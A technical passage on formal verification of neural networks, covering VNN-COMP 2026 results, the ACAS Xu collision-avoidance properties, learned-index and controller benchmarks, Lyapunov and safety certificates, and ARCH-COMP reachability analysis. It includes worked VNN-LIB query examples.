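In the competition, the time limit averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 33, with 22 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and NeuralSAT settled 20, with 16 proofs and four counterexamples. PyRAT settled 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

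The winner's 63 percent is largely due to how Kaulen built the set. In his own runs, which allowed more time, α,β-CROWN had already settled 42 of the 60 instances and solved 95 percent of the full 60,000. If he had selected instances by a different verifier's running times, the set would have contained other images, and the gap between the tools might have been smaller.

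## Output bounds and linear rules stated by a designer

Local robustness starts from a data point. A designer often also knows rules that should hold over whole ranges of inputs, whatever the data look like. For example, a collision warning system should not give the all-clear while another aircraft is close ahead and flying towards it. For a network N with outputs y = N(x), such a rule reads

```
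for every x:  if l_i <= x_i <= u_i for every input i,
              then c_1*y_1 + ... + c_m*y_m <= d
```

The limits l_i and u_i describe the situation, and the numbers c_1 to c_m and d describe what the designer requires of the outputs. A rule may also combine several boxes or several inequalities.

Local robustness has the same form. In the small network from the worked example, "class 0 beats class 1" is the inequality −y0 + y1 < 0, and the box runs from 0.5 to 0.7 in x0 and from 0.1 to 0.3 in x1. A designer might instead require that y1 stay at or below 0.2 while both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5. The network satisfies this requirement because x0 + x1 never exceeds 1 there, which makes y1 exactly 0.1. A verifier treats the two queries alike, and the only difference is that the first box comes from a data point and the second from knowledge about the task.

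A robustness box is narrow in every direction, while a designer's rule may let some inputs vary over their full range, and larger regions are usually harder to verify. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked both kinds of property on networks from the same aircraft system. Proving robustness around one data point took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at radius 0.1. The paper also proved that queries with linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of a ReLU network are NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case.

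### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a system intended to improve on the collision warnings that all large commercial aircraft carry today. It began as a table that maps sensor measurements to advice. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers trained an array of 45 neural networks to imitate it. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

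Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the angle at which the intruder appears, relative to the direction of flight
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation also matter. The developers picked five values for the previous advice and nine for the time, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations.

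The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system chooses the advice with the *lowest* score, whereas the image classifiers in the previous section choose the class with the highest.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties and tried to prove them. The table gives the properties in words and the number of networks on which each was proven, refuted or left undecided.

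| Property | Situation and requirement | 2017: proven / refuted / undecided | 2017: running time | 2026: proven / refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 41 / 0 / 4 | 110 hours | 45 / 0 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 / 35 / 0 | 23 hours | 6 / 39 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 / 0 / 0 | 7.8 hours | 42 / 3 |
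| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 / 0 / 0 | 3.5 hours | 42 / 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 / 0 / 0 | 5.4 hours | 1 / 0 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 / 0 / 0 | 50 hours | 1 / 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 / 0 / 1 | timed out | 0 / 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: "clear" or weak left | 0 / 1 / 0 | 11 hours | 0 / 1 |
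| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right: strong left | 1 / 0 / 0 | 28 hours | 1 / 0 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 / 0 / 0 | 5.5 hours | 1 / 0 |

The 2017 times exclude runs that timed out. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list a result for every instance but don't name the property. The last column is based on the assumption that the list goes through the properties in order, which fits the totals and the known results for the single-network properties.

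### Four properties with their numbers

The formal definitions give distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Here are four of them, with "clear" standing for the score of "clear of conflict":

```
Property 1   distance >= 55947.691,  own speed >= 1145,  intruder speed <= 60
             required: clear <= 1500

Property 2   same ranges as property 1
             required: clear is not the highest score

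Property 3   1500 <= distance <= 1800,  -0.06 <= angle <= 0.06,
             heading >= 3.10,  own speed >= 980,  intruder speed >= 960
             required: clear is not the lowest score

Property 5   250 <= distance <= 400,  0.2 <= angle <= 0.4,
             -3.141592 <= heading <= -3.136592,
             100 <= own speed <= 400,  0 <= intruder speed <= 400
             required: strong right is the lowest score
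```

Property 1 leaves both angles free, so it covers an intruder about 17 kilometres away or more, in any direction and on any heading. It limits the score for "clear" but does not require the network to choose "clear". If a turn scored 1,200 and "clear" scored 1,400, the network would advise the turn and still satisfy the property.

The distance of 55947.691 feet looks oddly exact because it corresponds to 0.6 in the scaled inputs that the networks take. The competition's files contain the scaled values.

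The query again describes a violation. For property 3, "clear" must not have the lowest score, so a violation is an input at which it does. In original units, the file would look like this:

```
(assert (>= X_0 1500))  (assert (<= X_0 1800))      ; distance
(assert (>= X_1 -0.06)) (assert (<= X_1 0.06))      ; angle to the intruder
(assert (>= X_2 3.10))  (assert (<= X_2 3.141593))  ; intruder's heading
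(assert (>= X_3 980))   (assert (<= X_3 1200))      ; own speed
(assert (>= X_4 960))   (assert (<= X_4 1200))      ; intruder's speed

; violation: "clear" (Y_0) scores at most as high as each turn
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The four output constraints are joined with "and" because they must all hold at once. A robustness query would need "or" instead. Property 5 also needs "or", because strong right must have the lowest score, and any other advice that scores at least as low breaks the rule.

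Property 8 allows two kinds of advice, "clear" and weak left, so one of them must have the lowest score. The property fails when any of the other three scores lower than both, which gives three cases with two inequalities each.

### From days to seconds

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues built for these networks, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the ranges of the variables during the search. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to fix the inputs of all the others on one side of zero.

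Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks. Each query tested whether one output can reach a given value. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. With four hours per query, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Among the SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none.

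The ten properties were much harder. The runs that finished took about ten days of computing in total. Property 1 took more than four of those days, and its average proof took 2.7 hours. By 2021, Bak and colleagues note, some ACAS Xu instances took less than a second, while loading a tool's software could take five seconds, so the organisers began to subtract start-up time from the results. Marabou, which is built around the Reluplex procedure, entered that year.

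In 2026, three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. Excluding start-up time, PyRAT proved property 1 on each of the 45 networks in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, or a little over a minute in total. Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds on property 6, which had taken Reluplex 50 hours. α,β-CROWN refuted property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out, in 0.37 seconds.

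Some of this gain comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on a machine with a modern graphics processor. But better algorithms must account for much of it, because nnenum, from Stony Brook University, proved all 139 true instances using only ordinary processors. It missed three of the 47 counterexamples and was penalised for one of them, as the organisers penalise both incorrect answers and missing counterexamples.

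Among the other tools, CORA settled 184 instances and NeuralSAT settled 183. SuperSimple, which does not split, proved 54 and refuted 38, together about half of the total.

### Where the 47 counterexamples come from

Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks on the ten properties, 15 fewer than the competition, which checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. They did not check property 2 on the nine networks for which the previous advice was "clear", or properties 3 and 4 on the three of those networks where the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for at least another minute. Advising "clear" is presumably right on those three networks, because the aircraft will have passed each other long before they reach the same height.

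In the 2026 results, properties 3 and 4 fail on these three networks and hold on the other 42. The six counterexamples therefore show only that the competition applies the rule to networks the designers had exempted from it.

Another 39 counterexamples are for property 2. Katz and colleagues had found 35 networks that violated it, and later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat the previous advice, so a network whose last advice was a turn may rank "clear" last even when the intruder is far away. Of the 39 counterexamples from 2026, 34 are on networks that Katz and colleagues had checked and five are on networks they had left out.

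This leaves two of the 47, one each for properties 7 and 8. Katz and colleagues treated the counterexample to property 8 as a real fault. It showed that the network disagreed with the original table, which simulations had also found, and they planned to retrain the network. The benchmark is still a fair test of verifiers, because whether a counterexample is correct doesn't depend on whether the rule is a good one. But its counterexamples are little evidence of how often ACAS Xu gives bad advice.

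The two sets of results also disagree on one network. Reluplex and the 2026 tools both checked property 2 on 36 networks. Reluplex proved it on one and refuted it on 35, whereas the 2026 tools proved it on two and refuted it on 34. At least five tools proved it on each of those two networks, and none found a counterexample on either. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues warn does not guarantee soundness, so rounding may have produced a false counterexample in 2017. Alternatively, converting the network to ONNX may have changed it slightly.

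### Thresholds, interval pairs and if-then ranges

Three other benchmarks contain rules of this class, and two of them also contain other kinds. The table shows the most instances any tool settled in 2026.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proven | Refuted | Tools that settled every instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 3 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 32 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| NN4Sys (all properties) | 194 | 194 | 0 | 1 |
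| Collins RUL (all properties) | 62 | 45 | 17 | 7 |

TLLVerifyBench has the simplest rules. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, built it from two-level lattice networks with two inputs and one output. Such a network computes a set of linear functions of its inputs, finds the minimum in each of several groups, and returns the largest minimum. Ferlez wanted to compare general-purpose verifiers with special algorithms that can verify these networks quickly, but only general-purpose tools took part in 2026.

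Both inputs range from −2 to 2 in every instance, and the property compares the output with one number:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -2)) (assert (<= X_0 2))
(assert (>= X_1 -2)) (assert (<= X_1 2))
(assert (<= Y_0 1.7))
```

The value 1.7 is invented for this example. In the benchmark, a random procedure picks the threshold and the direction of the inequality, so the rule has no meaning outside the competition. The procedure aims for a threshold that is equally likely to fall inside or outside the network's output range. A counterexample exists for both directions of the inequality if the threshold is inside the range, but for only one if it is outside. About three quarters of the instances should therefore be sat, but only 12 of the 32 are. Ferlez says the scheme favours counterexamples but does not explain this shortfall.

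The networks have between 17,000 and 67 million weights, most of them zero, because Ferlez stacked several computation paths into one ordinary network that more tools can read. Five tools still settled every instance. One of them, SobolBox, only samples and optimises, so its unsat answers are not proofs. Its answers were correct here because the networks have only two inputs, and dense sampling covers the region well.

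NN4Sys contains networks that replace parts of computer systems. Two of its eleven networks are learned indexes, which predict a record's position in a database from its key. The database then searches only near the predicted position, so the prediction error needs a known bound. The property consists of many pairs of intervals, and the network must map every key in an input interval to a position in the matching output interval.

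Suppose keys from 5,000 to 5,100 are stored at positions 200 to 210, and keys from 5,100 to 5,400 at positions 210 to 220. If the prediction may be off by up to 20 positions, the first group must land between 180 and 230 and the second between 190 and 240. The query lists every way to miss:

```
(assert (or
  (and (>= X_0 5000) (<= X_0 5100) (<= Y_0 180))
  (and (>= X_0 5000) (<= X_0 5100) (>= Y_0 230))
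  (and (>= X_0 5100) (<= X_0 5400) (<= Y_0 190))
  (and (>= X_0 5100) (<= X_0 5400) (>= Y_0 240))))
```

One unsat answer then covers every key in the listed intervals, including keys not yet in the database. These rules come from the task, but their numbers come from the stored data and have to change whenever enough records move.

α,β-CROWN proved all 194 NN4Sys instances, Vibecheck 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121, and no other tool proved more than 37. Ladner and colleagues give no separate figures for the learned indexes. The other networks predict how many records a database query will return or choose the quality of a video stream, and some of their properties require that a larger input gives a larger output. The proposers, the α,β-CROWN team and two collaborators at Northeastern University, also simplified the learned index. The original design is a tree of networks in which one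 network's prediction decides which network runs next. Verifiers handle such a switch badly, so the proposers trained one larger network instead. The proofs are about this replacement, and a database that uses the tree would need its own.

The Collins benchmark comes from Collins Aerospace. Its three convolutional networks take sensor measurements from a period of flight and estimate a mechanical component's remaining useful life (RUL), which is how much longer it will last. Airlines could use these estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of at fixed intervals.

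Some properties in the benchmark are "if-then" rules, which require the estimated life to lie in an expected range whenever certain inputs lie in given ranges. Such a rule might require an estimate below 50 hours when vibration is strong over the whole period. The benchmark also contains monotonicity properties and robustness properties, in which 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40 percent. Seven tools settled all 62 instances. CORA proved the same 45 instances as those tools but found none of the 17 counterexamples, while SobolBox found all 17 but returned only one unsat answer. The published results do not separate the kinds of property, so they do not show how many of the if-then rules hold.

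### What a proven rule leaves open

A verifier checks whether the network satisfies the rule, not whether the rule is right. Katz and colleagues got a sat answer for both property 2 and property 8, but they decided that property 2 was too strict a rule and that the network was wrong on property 8. A sat answer does not show which is at fault, so people who understood the system had to examine the counterexamples. For property 8 they could compare the network with the table it imitates, but this comparison is not always decisive, because the networks sometimes perform better than the table.

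A mistake in the rule can be easier to miss when the answer is unsat, because there is no example to inspect. Property 3 covers an intruder whose relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where π is exactly opposite. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder one degree off to the other side has a heading close to −π and falls outside the rule, although the danger is practically the same. The 42 proofs do not cover this half of the near head-on encounters.

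The covered region is also small. The networks accept distances up to about 60,760 feet, all angles and headings, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of this space by volume. Volume is a crude measure because most of the space contains no danger, but the ten properties still leave many dangerous encounters without any rule. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to a single network, so the benchmark includes no proof that the other 44 networks advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches closely from the left. The proofs also treat the time until loss of vertical separation as one of nine fixed values, while in flight it changes continuously.

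Even inside the covered region, obeying the rule may not prevent a collision. In property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft only about 22 feet to the side, even if it started instantly. The rule would be more useful at a greater distance, where a turn has time to work, but property 3 only covers distances up to 1,800 feet.

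Property 3 also accepts any of the four turns. A network could therefore satisfy it while advising strong left at one point and strong right at a neighboring point, and an aircraft following that advice might swing back and forth as it approached the intruder. Ruling this out requires a model of how both aircraft move and a proof about the whole encounter. Katz and colleagues left this to later work, which would combine their method with an existing analysis of ACAS X that looks for regions where collisions cannot occur.

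## Safety and stability of neural network controllers

The ACAS Xu rules concern the network's advice at a single moment, so a network can satisfy them and still let two aircraft collide. Ruling out a collision requires a proof about the closed loop, meaning the controller and the system it controls, together over time.

The competition's early controller benchmarks were more limited. In 2022 it included fully connected ReLU networks trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. They had 128 to 512 neurons and 4 to 8 inputs. Each network was only the controller, so a query could cover its outputs for a range of inputs but not where the system ends up after those outputs take effect.

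A closed loop usually runs in steps. In each step, the controller reads the current state, such as a position and a speed, and chooses an action. The system then moves to its next state according to a rule called the dynamics. A claim about all future steps involves an infinite sequence of states, but a query covers one pass through a network. The claim can still be proved by finding a condition on a single step that, if it holds for every state in a region, implies the claim.

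### Lyapunov functions

Suppose the system should settle at a target state, which we can call 0. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, roughly a measure of how far the system still has to go. Write next(x) for the state one step after x, with the controller's action included. The conditions are

```
V(0) = 0  and  V(x) > 0    for every other state x in the region
V(next(x)) < V(x)          for every state x in the region except 0
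```

If V is continuous and falls at every step, the state has to approach 0. Assuming the dynamics are continuous and the region is closed and bounded, the fall per step has a positive minimum outside any small neighbourhood of 0, so the state cannot stay outside that neighbourhood forever.

This argument is incomplete if the state can leave the region where the conditions hold. Take two state variables between −1 and 1 and V = |x1| + 0.1·|x2|. A step from (1, 0.5) to (0.2, 3) lowers V from 1.05 to 0.5, but the new state lies outside the region, where the conditions have not been checked. The usual remedy is to restrict the claim to starting states with V(x) ≤ c, where c is small enough that all such states lie inside the region. In this example c can be at most 0.1. V never rises, so the state stays in this set.

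### A one-dimensional example

Let the state be a single number x, the next state 0.5x + u and the controller u = −0.2x. A good candidate for V is |x|, which two ReLUs can compute exactly. A verifier needs all of this in one network, so the dynamics and V go into the ONNX file with the controller:

```
u    = -0.2*x
next = 0.5*x + u
y0   = [ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x)] - [ReLU(next) + ReLU(-next)]
```

The output y0 is V(x) − V(next), the amount by which V falls in one step. The property is that y0 is positive whenever |x| is between 0.1 and 1, and the query describes a violation:

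```
(declare-const X_0 Real)   ; current state
(declare-const Y_0 Real)   ; fall in V over one step

(assert (or
  (and (>= X_0 0.1)  (<= X_0 1.0)  (<= Y_0 0))
  (and (>= X_0 -1.0) (<= X_0 -0.1) (<= Y_0 0))))
```

The next state is 0.3x, so y0 = 0.7·|x|, which is at least 0.07 in both cases. The query is therefore unsat, and V falls at every step from every state in the two intervals.

This query must exclude the states around 0. At x = 0 the system is already at its target and V cannot decrease, so y0 = 0 would count as a violation and the answer would be sat.

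The query is still unsat when the 0 in `(<= Y_0 0)` is replaced by 0.06, which proves that each step lowers V by more than 0.06. A state that starts with |x| ≤ 1 therefore gets below 0.1 within 15 steps, since 15 × 0.06 = 0.9. This bound is loose, because the state actually takes at most two steps, from 1 to 0.3 to 0.09. A second query, with x between −0.1 and 0.1 and the violation V(next) ≥ 0.1, covers what happens afterwards. It is also unsat, so the state never leaves the small interval again, even though each query covers only a single step.

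Plain ranges are too loose even for this tiny network. For x between 0.1 and 1, they allow V(next) to be 0.48 while V(x) is 0.1. Linear bounds give the next state exactly, as 0.3x.

A sat answer is harder to interpret. With the controller changed to u = −x, the next state is −0.5x, so the state halves in size at every step and settles at 0. The query is still sat for V = ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(−x), because V rises from 1 to 2 when the system moves from x = 1 to −0.5. This counterexample shows that this V does not prove stability, but another function, such as |x|, may still do so.

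### Safety certificates

Safety requires less than stability, because the system can move anywhere as long as it never reaches a forbidden state. Checking that the current state is allowed isn't enough. For example, suppose a car is driving towards a wall and can slow down by at most 5 metres per second each second. At 10 metres per second, it needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 5 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

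A safety certificate is a function h that separates such doomed states from safe ones. The states with h(x) ≤ 0 form the safe set, and two conditions make it trustworthy:

```
constraint satisfaction:  if h(x) <= 0, then x is an allowed state
forward invariance:       if h(x) <= 0, then h(next(x)) <= 0
```

A system that starts in the safe set stays in it because the second condition applies at every step, and the first condition ensures that every state along the way is allowed. For the car, h could be v²/10 − d, where v is its speed and d its distance from the wall. Then h ≤ 0 means that the car is at least its braking distance from the wall. Forward invariance holds only if the controller brakes hard enough in time, so it is a property of the controller and the car together.

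The cersyve benchmark checks both conditions for certificates that are themselves neural networks. Yujie Yang and co-proposers from Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon built it from common control tasks with two to six state variables. They put the dynamics, the constraint and the controller into the network, so the only input is the state, and the output constraints are two inequalities, one for each condition. The input region is the whole bounded state space, which the proposers present as the main difference from most other benchmarks, including ACAS Xu.

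The proposers describe nine tasks with two networks each, one with a pre-trained certificate and the other with a fine-tuned certificate. The 2026 set has only 12 networks, each with one query. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 queries, with six proofs and six counterexamples. This even split would be expected if the fine-tuned certificates are valid and the pre-trained ones are not, but Ladner and colleagues do not break the results down that way.

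SuperSimple's quick search found all six counterexamples, but it proved none of the six true properties because, without splitting, its bounds over the whole state space were too loose.

### LSNC-ReLU: rings around a quadrotor's target

LSNC-ReLU, from the α,β-CROWN team, is about stability. The system is a simplified quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The team trained a controller and a Lyapunov function V for it. Each of the 80 instances covers the states where V(x) is between two randomly chosen levels, c1 and c2.

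The one-dimensional example had the same form, since the states with |x| between 0.1 and 1 are a ring between two levels of V. In six dimensions a ring can have a complicated shape that no small list of boxes describes. But V is an output of the network, so the file can give a large box for the inputs and put the ring among the output constraints. With V(x) as a second output Y_1, the earlier query becomes

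```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0)) (assert (<= X_0 1.0))   ; box around the ring
(assert (>= Y_1 0.1))  (assert (<= Y_1 1.0))   ; the ring itself
(assert (<= Y_0 0))                            ; V does not fall
```

The file is shorter, but the problem is harder because the box now contains states outside the ring, where V need not fall. A verifier has to split the box until it can show that each piece either lies outside the ring or contains only states where V falls. For positive x, one split at x = 0.05 is enough. When x is below 0.05, V is less than 0.1, so that piece lies outside the ring, and in the other piece V falls by at least 0.035.

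The table gives proofs and counterexamples on both benchmarks in 2026.

| Tool | cersyve (12): proven / refuted | LSNC-ReLU (80): proven / refuted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 / 6 | 68 / 12 |
| Vibecheck | 6 / 6 | 68 / 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 / 6 | none |
| PyRAT | 5 / 6 | 0 / 8 |
| CORA | 5 / 6 | did not enter |
| ACT | 3 / 6 | did not enter |
| NNV | 1 / 4 | 0 / 9 |
| SuperSimple | 0 / 6 | none |

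Only two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, proved any LSNC-ReLU instance, although the network has 275 parameters according to Ladner and colleagues, compared with about 1,000 for the smallest cersyve network. The output constraints for the rings and the time limit, which averaged less than half a minute, may both contribute to the difficulty. α,β-CROWN had an advantage because the benchmark came from its own team, but Vibecheck did equally well without it.

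The 68 proofs do not establish that the drone is stable, because the rings are random and may leave gaps. The 12 counterexamples are states where the Lyapunov condition fails, but as with the lopsided V above, this does not mean that the drone would crash from there.

The true equations of a quadrotor contain sines and cosines of its tilt. To avoid these, the benchmark replaces the equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. Even with a complete set of rings, every proof would therefore apply only to a drone that moves as the network predicts.

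How much this matters depends on the size of the approximation error. Suppose the true next state in the one-dimensional example differs from 0.5x + u by up to 0.05. From x = 0.1 the system moves to at most 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08, and V still falls. With an error of 0.1 it can move to 0.13, away from the target. The proof holds for the true system only if the error stays below 0.07, the smallest fall in V over the two intervals. For the quadrotor, the same conclusion would require a guaranteed bound on the small network's error over the whole region and a proof that V falls by enough to offset that error, and the benchmark's description contains neither.

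### ARCH-COMP: computing where the system can go

ARCH-COMP, another friendly competition, verifies systems that change continuously over time and works with the equations themselves. It has had a category for neural network controllers for eight years. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks, without ranking the tools. CROWN-Reach comes from the team behind α,β-CROWN. The 2025 edition used the same benchmarks and had NNV as a fifth tool (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025).

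These tools do not need a Lyapunov function or a certificate. They start with a set of initial states and compute the set of all states the system can reach:

1. Bound the controller's output over the current set, with methods like those in VNN-COMP.
2. Bound how the system moves until the controller acts again, given that range of outputs. Several tools use Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error margin.
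3. Take the resulting set as the new current set and repeat until the time is up.

If the computed sets never contain an unsafe state, the system is safe for the time they cover. The cruise control benchmark runs for 5 seconds with a control period of 0.1 seconds, so a tool has to analyze 50 control periods.

The overestimate from one step carries into the next, so the errors can grow quickly. For example, a system with next state 1.2x + u and controller u = −0.5x has a true next state of 0.7x, so any starting interval around 0 shrinks to 3 percent of its width in ten steps. A tool that bounds the two terms separately computes a range that becomes 1.7 times as wide at each step and reaches about 200 times its starting width after ten.

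| Benchmark | Claim | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s while the car ahead brakes | Proven by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight | One controller stays in a box for 20 s, two others reach a target within 5 s | All proven |
| Unicycle | Reach a target within 10 s | Proven by three tools |
| Vertical collision avoidance | Stay out of the collision zone for ten 1-second steps | Depends on the initial speed |
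| Single pendulum | Angle in range from 0.5 s to 1 s | Proven by three tools, refuted by immrax |
| Double pendulum | Stay in a box, two controllers | One proven, one refuted |
| Airplane | Stay within limits for 2 s | Refuted by three tools |
| Attitude control | Avoid an unsafe set for 3 s | Proven by three tools, immrax unclear |
| Quadrotor | Reach an altitude band and stay there, 5 s in total | Proven by two tools |
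| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | Undecided |
| Navigation | Avoid an obstacle and be in the goal region at 6 s, two controllers | Both proven |
| Cart-pole | Balanced and centred from 8 s to 10 s | Proven only for a smaller set of initial states |

For immrax on attitude control, the results table marks the property as refuted and the text calls it verified.

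Most of these claims contain a time, such as "within 10 seconds" or "from 8 seconds on". A single VNN-COMP query about one step cannot express a deadline. A proposer could chain 50 copies of the controller and the dynamics in one network, but that network would be 50 times as deep and would cover only the moments at which the controller acts. The ARCH-COMP tools also cover the motion in between, but their proofs hold only up to a time horizon. The four proofs for cruise control end after five seconds, while a Lyapunov function or a safety certificate, once proven, covers all later steps.

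Using the true equations makes the quadrotor harder to verify. This version has 12 state variables, and its equations contain sines, cosines and a tangent. CORA needed 33 seconds for it, while CROWN-Reach cut the initial set into 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the initial ranges were a hundred times narrower. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so the difficulty does not come from the networks alone.

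Training a controller to be more robust can make it much faster to verify. The navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

The results also depend on how a tool models the loop. In the pendulum benchmark, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds and its output stays constant in between. immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, and in that model the trajectory from one corner of the initial set misses the required range at 0.5 seconds. A tool that keeps the output constant between steps can correctly reach a different result, because the two systems differ slightly.

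The controller may also not be the cause of a refuted claim. The vertical collision avoidance benchmark is a closed-loop relative of ACAS Xu, with networks that advise the pilot to climb or descend. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet away in height, and the collision zone begins at 100 feet. If the pilot's response is always the middle of the allowed range, the claim holds when the aircraft close this gap at 19.5 or 22.5 feet per second and fails at 25.5 and 28.5. Advice can change the vertical speed by at most a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second every second. From 129 feet and 25.5 feet per second, the strongest allowed response leaves a gap of 108.9 feet after one second and 99.5 after two. The two refutations are not evidence about the quality of the networks, because no advice could have kept the aircraft out of the zone at 25.5 feet per second or at 28.5.

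ARCH-COMP has no counterpart to VNN-LIB. A plain text file describes what each system has to do, and participants copy the equations by hand from formats such as MATLAB functions. Sasaki and colleagues want a standard format that states the set of initial states, the control period and the kind of claim. VNN-COMP's 2026 adaptive cruise control benchmark already uses VNN-LIB 2.0 for a nonlinear property of a controller. Benchmark proposers limited to version 1.0, such as those of cersyve, had to put everything except the final inequalities into the network.

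## Properties built into the network because the format could not state them

The controller benchmarks build dynamics and certificates into the network. Proposers have used the same construction for power grids, generated images, and comparisons between two runs of a network. It works for any condition that a network can compute.

### The construction

Let f be the trained network and g a formula that may use both its input and its output. The claim is that g(x, f(x)) is at most 0 for every x in the input region. A proposer appends layers that compute g and saves the result as one larger network:

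```
h(x) = g(x, f(x))
```

The query is whether any x in the region makes h(x) positive. The VNN-LIB file then needs only the input bounds and one inequality on h, however complicated g is. If the claim has several parts, the larger network can return one output for each, and the file joins the violations with "or".

The small two-input network has the output y0 = ReLU(x0 − x1). Suppose a designer wants y0 to stay below x0 + 0.1 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. No single threshold on y0 expresses this, because y0 may reach 1 at the point (1, 0) but must stay below 0.1 where x0 = 0. A verifier like NNV stores a box for the inputs and half-spaces for the outputs, so it cannot store an inequality that mixes an input with an output.

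The larger network computes the amount by which y0 exceeds its limit:

```
y0 = ReLU(x0 - x1)
h  = y0 - x0 - 0.1
```

The second line needs x0 again after the ReLU layer. A skip connection, which carries a value past one or more layers, provides it. In the file, Y_0 now stands for h:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)   ; h, the excess over the limit

(assert (>= X_0 0)) (assert (<= X_0 1))
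(assert (>= X_1 0)) (assert (<= X_1 1))
(assert (>= Y_0 0))        ; violation
```

Plain ranges allow h to reach 0.9, and linear bounds still allow 0.4. Splitting on the ReLU gives two cases. If the ReLU returns zero, h is −x0 − 0.1, and otherwise h is −x1 − 0.1. Both are at most −0.1, so the answer is unsat.

A proposer could avoid the larger network by cutting the range of x0 into slices and giving each a constant limit. A slice that starts at a gets the limit a + 0.1, and since y0 can be as high as x0, the slice must be narrower than 0.1. Eleven slices are enough here. A smaller margin needs more slices, and a limit that depends on several inputs needs slices along each one, so the slice counts multiply.

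Agate, a 2026 entry by David Shriver, applies the construction to every query, merging the network and the property into a single model that it then attacks and bounds. Agate scored zero, but a last-minute bug had made its counterexamples invalid, so the score is little evidence against the approach.

Four benchmarks from 2026 depend on composed networks. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN.

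| Benchmark | What the network contains | Instances | Proven | Refuted | Undecided | Tools that settled every instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | image generator, controller, linear formula | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| ml4acopf | predictor, power-flow equations | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Distribution shift | image generator, digit classifier | 72 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| cGAN | image generator, discriminator | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

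### A limit that moves with the input

LinearizeNN has the same form as the small example. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed it, starting from a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. In the benchmark, a generator produces the image from four numbers and passes it to the controller. Two of the numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings.

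Arjomandbigdeli and Bak had approximated this controller with a set of linear formulas, each valid in one part of the input space. The benchmark checks how good the approximation is:

```
A*x + b + L  <=  N(x)  <=  A*x + b + U
```

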